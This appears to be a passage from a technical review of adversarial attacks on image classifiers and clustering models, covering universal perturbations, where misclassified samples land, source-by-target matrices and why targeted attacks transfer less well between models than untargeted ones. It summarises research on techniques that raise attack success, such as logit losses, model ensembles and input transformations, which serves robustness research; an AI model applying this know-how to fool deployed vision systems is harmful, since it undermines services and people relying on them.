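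The classes that a universal attack most often produces can also depend on how much it is allowed to change the images. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacks ImageNet classifiers by passing every image through the same small filter, optimised on 1,000 examples. With a 5 by 5 filter that caused a typical pixel error of about 3% of the full range, a ResNet classified 39.1% of the successfully attacked images as "window screen". When the filter was allowed an error of about 10%, the most common class was "swing", with 20.1%, and none of the five most common classes was the same as at the lower setting. If the most common classes depended only on the sizes of the classifier's regions, at least some of them should have appeared at both settings.

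### Errors between similar classes

When an attack gives each image its own perturbation, the class an image ends up in depends much more on its original class. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, selected 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on one network with PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack, and recorded which class the other networks assigned to them. This produced 289,244 examples that fooled another network.

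In 71.1% of these cases, the new class was among the network's five most likely classes for the clean image. One of those five was the correct class, so most errors fell within just four of the 999 incorrect classes for each image. Many errors also stayed within a group of related classes, such as dog breeds. A larger group will contain more errors by chance, so the last column gives the expected share if every incorrect class were equally likely.

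| Group | Classes in group | Errors within the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Cats and relatives | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Equipment | 37 | 20.7% | 3.6% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Dogs have the highest percentage of errors within their own group, but cats stand out more after accounting for group size, with about 43 times as many such errors as expected by chance. Mechanisms show almost no effect, perhaps because objects with this label in the ImageNet hierarchy don't necessarily look alike.

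Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many successful untargeted attacks on ImageNet cause plausible mistakes between similar classes, and that researchers should report which classes the samples end up in. The result also suggests that similar classes tend to have neighbouring regions, but the attack may have exaggerated this tendency. It stopped as soon as an example fooled a network, which favours the classes that are easiest to reach. It also used targeted losses on a different network to make the perturbations, so the samples did not necessarily end up in the closest classes. The maximum-norm budget for PGD was 38/255, much larger than the usual 8/255.

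A later paper with a similar title, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), repeated the graph of destinations on a smaller image collection, VOC2012. It found both a few dominant labels and strong links within categories, such as between cats and dogs. The clustering results look more like the dominant labels than like the errors that Ozbulak and colleagues found, as one would expect if the shared generator were responsible. But the comparison can't settle whether it was, because the attacks also differed in their losses, budgets and models.

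### How to build a source-by-target matrix

Untargeted attacks show only the class that each sample ends up in. A source-by-target matrix of targeted attack results also covers the other classes that the sample could have reached. To build one for a frozen model, a researcher takes samples from each cluster i, attacks all of them towards every other cluster j, and enters the share of successes in row i and column j. Entering the median size of the smallest successful perturbation instead avoids having to choose a budget. If the rows are true classes, the researcher should leave out samples that the model already assigns to j, because they need no perturbation.

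The matrix below is for the three clusters on a line. Each cell gives the success rates with budgets of 1 and 4, followed by the median distance.

| From | To cluster 1 | To cluster 2 | To cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | – | 33% / 100% / 2 | 0% / 0% / 7 |
| Cluster 2 | 33% / 100% / 2 | – | 0% / 100% / 3 |
| Cluster 3 | 0% / 0% / 8 | 33% / 67% / 3 | – |

The average of a column in the matrix measures how easily samples from other clusters reach that column's cluster. With a budget of 4, it is 83% for cluster 2 and 50% for each of the other clusters. The untargeted destinations show only where each sample goes when it takes the shortest way out. Only one of the three samples in cluster 2 moves to cluster 3 that way, but all three can reach it with a budget of 4.

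A matrix is asymmetric when moving from i to j is easier than moving from j to i. With a budget of 1, a third of the samples in cluster 3 can reach cluster 2, but none in cluster 2 can reach cluster 3. With a budget of 4, the asymmetry reverses: two thirds of the samples in cluster 3 can reach cluster 2, and all of those in cluster 2 can reach cluster 3. The boundary between the clusters is at 7 in both cases, but the samples in cluster 3 are more spread out, with one very close to the boundary and another far from it. Asymmetry therefore reflects where the samples lie relative to the boundary, which is no easier to cross in one direction than the other.

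The choice of attack can distort the matrix in several ways:

- **Budget.** If it is too small, nearly every entry is 0%, and if it is too large, nearly every entry is 100%. Either way, the differences between pairs disappear.
- **Loss.** With the squared distance to e_t, very unlikely targets can look more remote than they are, because that loss barely pushes samples towards them.
- **Optimiser.** A fixed number of steps may be enough for close targets but not for distant ones. If the attacker trains one generator for each target, a badly trained generator lowers a whole column.

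Attacks give only upper bounds on distances, so a high entry in a distance matrix may also mean that the attack was poor. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so 100 samples per pair require 9,000 attacks and still leave a standard error of 5 percentage points for a success rate of 50%. ImageNet has 999,000 pairs, so a full matrix is rarely practical there.

### Matrices in recent work

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define entry (i, j) of the matrix as the probability that a random sample of class i has a point within the budget that is assigned to class j. In their 2026 experiments, they computed the full matrices and found no pair of classes that was practically out of reach. They omitted the matrices for lack of space, so readers cannot check whether certain classes were easy to reach from every other class, or how asymmetric the pairs were.

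*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does show a matrix for CIFAR-10, but its method changes the strength of filters inside the network, not the input. Changing the prediction from a vehicle to an animal succeeded 78% of the time, and the reverse succeeded 36% of the time. Deer and birds were hard to change into other classes and easy to change other classes into, while cars and trucks were the opposite. The paper suggests that the network may spread animal features over more filters, which would make them harder to suppress. This asymmetry may not carry over to attacks on the input, because changing filters directly may produce internal states that no small change to an image could cause.

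Other studies report a success rate for each target class but combine all the source classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested five target classes from CIFAR-100 on five networks, using perturbations made on a different model. The success rate was between 85.0% and 95.6% for "bicycle" and between 14.6% and 26.5% for "road". "Road" was the hardest target on every network, so the difficulty probably has more to do with the class, or with how the attack represents it, than with any one network's boundaries. The paper's explanation is that networks recognise some classes by colours or broad shapes that a small perturbation can hardly imitate.

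The similarity between source and target also seems to matter for targeted attacks. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacked 12 models that take both images and text, aiming to make each source image resemble a chosen target image. For all 12 models, the source and target were slightly more similar in successful attacks than in failed ones, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares the content of images. The paper warns that this is only a correlation. To test whether similarity itself helps, one could pair each source image with several targets of varying similarity, which would fill in a row of the matrix.

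## Why targeted attacks transfer less well between models

When an attacker makes a perturbation on one model, the source model, and tries it on another, an untargeted attack often still works. A targeted attack is more likely to fail, with the second model making a different error from the one the attacker chose.

The measured transfer rate depends on which attacks it counts. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines it as the probability that an attack succeeds on the second model given that it succeeded on the source model, so failures on the source do not count as failures to transfer. If an attack succeeds on the source for 50 of 100 images and on both models for 20, this rate is 40%. Most of the figures below are plain success rates on the second model, but the difference is usually small because the attacks nearly always succeed on their source.

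### Leaving a region and entering one

Suppose two models give a sample the same logits: 8 for its original class c, 6 for a similar class a, and 0 for the target t. On the source model, a targeted perturbation lowers the first logit by 6 and raises the third by 10, which gives (2, 6, 10), so the attack succeeds. The second model responds to the same perturbation in the same way, but only with a fraction s of the strength. Its logits are

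(8 − 6s, 6, 10s)

The second model stops assigning the sample to its original class c once s exceeds one third, because the logit for another class, a, is then higher than the logit for c. It assigns the sample to the target class t only once s exceeds 0.6, when the logit for t becomes higher than the logit for a. At s = 0.5, the logits are 5 for c, 6 for a and 5 for t, so the model assigns the sample to a, which is enough for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one.

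Class a has the highest score here even though the perturbation does not change its score. In practice, the perturbation will also change the second model's scores in ways it did not change the source model's. If an unrelated class's score rises as a result, that can help an untargeted attack but can only hinder a targeted one.

Targeted attacks should transfer even less well when the target is more precise. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that this is why targeted attacks on speech recognition seldom transfer. An attacker on CIFAR-10 chooses from ten labels, while one who wants a particular five-word English transcript chooses from about 10²⁶ possibilities.

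### The first tests on ImageNet

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared how well untargeted and targeted attacks transfer between five ImageNet classifiers. They used 100 images that all five classified correctly, and for each image they chose by hand a target class that had little to do with the true one. They also attacked four of the models at once and tested the resulting images on the fifth. The table gives the success rate on each tested model. For attacks made using a single source model, the rate is an average over the other four models as sources.

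| Tested model | Untargeted, one source | Targeted, one source | Untargeted, four sources | Targeted, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 74.3% | 2.5% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0% | 1.5% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 1.5% | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 80.0% | 1.3% | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 88.5% | 1.0% | 95% | 11% |

When Liu and colleagues made targeted attacks using a single source model, the attacks always succeeded on that model but almost never on other models. Increasing the perturbation budget did not improve transfer. The typical pixel error was already about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, more than the common maximum-norm budget of 16 allows.

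Attacking several models at once made targeted attacks transfer much better. The attack maximises the average probability that the four source models give to the target class t, so it has to find changes that affect more than one of them. Part of the gain may come from similarity between the models, since three of the five are ResNets. When the tested model was a ResNet, the other two ResNets were among the sources, and the targeted rates were well above those for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The targeted images also had larger perturbations than before, with a typical error of about 30.

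The average probability of t can be high even if one source model doesn't classify the image as t. If three models give t a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is still 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29. The individual source models classified the attacked images as t only 63% to 99% of the time.

### What the decision regions looked like

To see why untargeted attacks transfer better than targeted ones, Liu and colleagues plotted the class that each of five models assigned to points on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was the gradient direction of VGG-16 and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. The boundary around the correct class was in nearly the same place on all five models, so a perturbation that left the region on one model tended to leave it on the others. Along the gradient, the first wrong class was "orange" on all three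 ResNets. Further from the photograph, the models assigned different classes.

No model predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on this plane. A one-step attack along the gradient explores even less than the plane, which helps explain why such attacks usually missed their target even on the source model.

Another plot used the direction of a targeted perturbation made on every model except ResNet-101. The target regions of the four source models overlapped well. ResNet-101's target region had almost the same centre but was much smaller. A perturbation that stops just inside a source model's target region can therefore easily miss another model's target region. These plots show a few planes through one image, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

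Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different models were almost at right angles. This may still be consistent with the matching boundaries, because a cosine near zero can be far above chance. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.05 would be almost 20 times what chance typically produces.

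### Going deeper into the target region

If the target region is smaller on the second model, the attacker should aim for the middle of the region on the source model. Cross-entropy makes this difficult because its gradient fades, so Zhao and colleagues maximise the target logit instead.

If their loss raises t's logit by 20 instead of 10 in the example, while c's logit still falls by 6, the second model assigns the sample to t once s exceeds 0.31. This is about half the response required before.

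Targeted attacks need many steps to get that far. Most earlier studies stopped at 20, the usual number for untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, with a maximum-norm budget of 16/255. Each cell below gives the targeted success rates in per cent after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Source → tested model | Cross-entropy | Target logit |
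|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.9 |

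When targeted attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two losses gave almost the same success rate after 20 steps but differed by 30 percentage points after 300, so a short test would have hidden most of the advantage. The choice of models mattered at least as much as the loss, since no setting achieved a success rate above 10% from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3.

All these attacks also randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation could not depend on details that affected only the source model at one exact scale. When Zhao and colleagues tested their three transfer techniques separately, only this one produced substantial targeted transfer. Adding momentum, or smoothing the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, made little difference alone.

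The advantage of the logit loss also depends on the target. With the runner-up class as t, cross-entropy did slightly better, at 89.9% against 83.8%. With the least likely class as t, the logit loss did much better, at 52.8% against 25.1%. This fits the example, because a low-ranked target must outscore more classes on the second model.

Targeted attacks still transferred less well than untargeted ones when Zhao and colleagues tested them on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They made the perturbations on four models together and submitted 100 images. The target label appeared in the service's answer for 18% of images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. The correct label disappeared for 51% of images with either loss, which counts as untargeted success.

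### Transfer rates in 2025 and 2026

The highest recent targeted rates are much closer to untargeted ones. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many published attacks under common settings, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, ResNet-50 as the source model. They compared nine targeted attacks that transform the input, and the strongest was Learn to Transform (L2T), which chooses a new combination of image transformations at every step. The strongest untargeted attack in the corresponding comparison was OPS, which applies randomly chosen transformations and random perturbations.

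| Tested model | L2T, targeted | L2T, untargeted | OPS, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.5% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 88.6% | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 79.4% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 41.5% | 63.2% | 90.6% |
| PiT | 75.3% | 80.6% | 95.3% |
| Visformer | 93.6% | 88.0% | 97.1% |
| Swin | 84.3% | 86.4% | 96.3% |
| Adversarially trained model | 0.2% | 48.6% | 60.9% |
| DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model | 2.9% | 42.1% | 88.9% |

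On the seven undefended models, L2T has an average success rate of 77.6% for targeted attacks and OPS has one of 96.5% for untargeted attacks, a gap of 19 points. In 2016, the gap with a single source model was almost 80 points. The logit attack rarely transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, but targeted attacks on Inception-v3 now succeed about four times in five.

The remaining gap is somewhat larger than it looks in the table, because the targeted attacks had 300 steps and the untargeted ones only 10. This difference probably explains the odd result for Visformer, where L2T did better with a target than without one.

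In Wang and colleagues' table, L2T matches or beats *Everywhere Attack* (2025) on every model, so the table doesn't support their claim that Everywhere Attack is the best of the nine methods. Everywhere Attack, which aims at the target class in many parts of the image at once, averages 54% on the seven undefended models, although it is designed specifically for targeted transfer and L2T is not.

Against most defences, the gap between untargeted and targeted success has hardly closed. L2T reached its target on 0.2% of images on the adversarially trained model. The untargeted figures for that model are inflated because they include images it misclassifies without any attack. Even very weak attacks score about 40% on it, so OPS probably adds only about 20 points. On DiffPure, however, weak attacks score around 10% and OPS almost 90%, so the gap there is real. The same table lists targeted rates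 for OPS of 36% to 70% on defended models, but only 13% to 34% on undefended ones. This is so unlikely that the higher figures may be ordinary misclassification rates entered by mistake.

Progress also depends on the method and the budget. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) used a basic momentum attack from ResNet-50 at 16/255 and reached random targets on 0.2% of images for a Swin model and 0.6% for Inception-v3. So the progress comes from better attacks, not from the tested models becoming easier to steer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that most attacks have targeted transfer rates of nearly 0% at a budget of 4/255, and recommends untargeted attacks as the main test at that budget.

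### Do models share features of the target class?

Targeted transfer can work only if a perturbation towards t contains something that other models also associate with t. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that it does. They argue that images contain patterns, which they call non-robust features, that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these features, but training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them, and two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn some of the same ones.

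They tested this by building a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take an ordinary trained classifier and an image from its training set.
2. Choose a target class t, and perturb the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to t.
3. Label the perturbed image t, although it still looks like its original class.
4. Train a new classifier on such images only, then test it on normal images with their correct labels.

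In one version, each image got a random target t. In the other, t depended on the image's original class, so that, for example, every dog might become a cat. The table gives accuracy on normal test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

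With random targets, an image's visible content is almost unrelated to its label, so the new classifier must have learned mainly from the perturbations. However, the perturbation may also slightly strengthen visible features of the target class t, which the classifier could also learn from. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, and Ilyas and colleagues cite his finding that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

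The fixed targets mostly rule this out. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that relies on visible content will label normal dogs as cats and get them all wrong. An accuracy of 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%, means that the perturbations towards "cat" contained patterns that normal cats also have, and that the new classifier often relied on these patterns more than on the visible content.

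This supports the idea that models share features of t, but it doesn't imply that 44% or 63% of targeted attacks will transfer. A classifier can learn a faint pattern by accumulating it over thousands of training images, but in a transfer attack the pattern in a single image has to outweigh the visible content and every competing class. If the second model relies on the shared features less than the source does, its response s is small, and the sample may leave c without reaching t.

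Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks from ResNet-50 transferred more often to the designs that learned more from these images. Five designs are few, but one would expect this result if transfer depends on shared features.

Targeted attacks seem to transfer well between very similar networks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) trained several ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and counted an attack as successful only if it produced the target class. Universal perturbations of the input worked about as well on the other networks as on the source network, or slightly worse. So targeted attacks can transfer when the models have the same design and training data and there are only ten classes.

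Nakkiran (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples reflect no real feature of the data. He constructed perturbations that fool one classifier by exploiting its peculiarities and are designed not to transfer to others. He found that a new classifier trained on these examples could not learn the normal classes.

Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples, and that such features are enough to keep ordinary classifiers vulnerable. They also argue that the result supports their view, because a new classifier learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. The reply is convincing about transfer, but it doesn't establish how much of a typical targeted perturbation consists of shared features and how much is specific to the source model. That proportion would largely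 determine the transfer rate.

Researchers also disagree about which features matter. Zhao and colleagues removed the perturbation budget and found that targeted perturbations began to look like the target class. They conclude that targeted transfer relies on robust features that people recognise too, while non-robust features are enough for untargeted transfer. The fixed-target experiment suggests that this division is too sharp, since its perturbations were targeted and small but still informative about t. However, *The Scissors Effect* partly supports the division. When the source was an adversarially trained network, which should rely less on non-robust features, the basic attack's targeted rate rose from 0.2% to 2.7% on the Swin model and from 0.6% to 5.2% on Inception-v3.

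### Finding cluster t on another model

These classifiers all use the same classes, but two clustering models have no shared set of clusters. As with a recomputed clustering, both the cluster numbers and the groups may differ. A targeted attacker therefore has to work out what "cluster t" corresponds to in the second model before checking whether the attack reached it. An untargeted attacker only has to compare the second model's assignments of the clean and attacked sample.

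Cluster numbers have no meaning that can be compared between models, so the attacker has to match clusters through their members. Liu and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose labels differ from ImageNet's, and had to judge by eye whether its answers were close to the target. Of the targeted images made using four models, 76% got labels unrelated to the true class, but only 18% got labels close to the target.

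Let Y_A and Y_B hold the one-hot assignments that the source and the second model give to the same n clean samples, with one row per sample. As before, the vector Y_A e_t marks the members of cluster t. Multiplying it by the transpose of Y_B counts how many of them fall in each cluster of the second model, and dividing by the size of cluster t gives their shares:

q = Y_Bᵀ Y_A e_t / n_t

If the two models group the data identically, q is also a one-hot vector, though the 1 may be in a different position. Otherwise, the source model's one-hot target is spread across several of the second model's clusters.

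Suppose cluster t has 100 members, and the second model puts 60 of them in its cluster 4, 35 in its cluster 7 and 5 elsewhere. Cluster 4 has 300 members, four fifths of them from outside t, while cluster 7 has 40, nearly all from t. Dividing the number of members a cluster shares with t by the number of points in either of the two gives 60/340, or 18%, for cluster 4 and 35/105, or 33%, for cluster 7, so cluster 7 is the closer match by this measure. Cluster 4 is the better target for an attacker who wants to be grouped with as many members of t as possible, and cluster 7 is better for one who wants few outsiders in the group.

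Imperfect matching between clusters also limits the transfer rate. If an attack made its samples indistinguishable from randomly chosen members of t, the second model would still put only 60% of them in cluster 4. A transfer rate of 55% would therefore be close to the best possible, although it would look mediocre for a classifier. The evaluator should match the clusters on clean data before the attack, since choosing the best match after seeing the results would inflate the transfer rate.

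To compute q, the attacker also needs the second model to assign enough clean samples, which takes queries that a pure transfer attack does not need. On a service like Face++, which groups each album from scratch, the attacker would have to include known members of the desired group in the same album and check which group number they receive.
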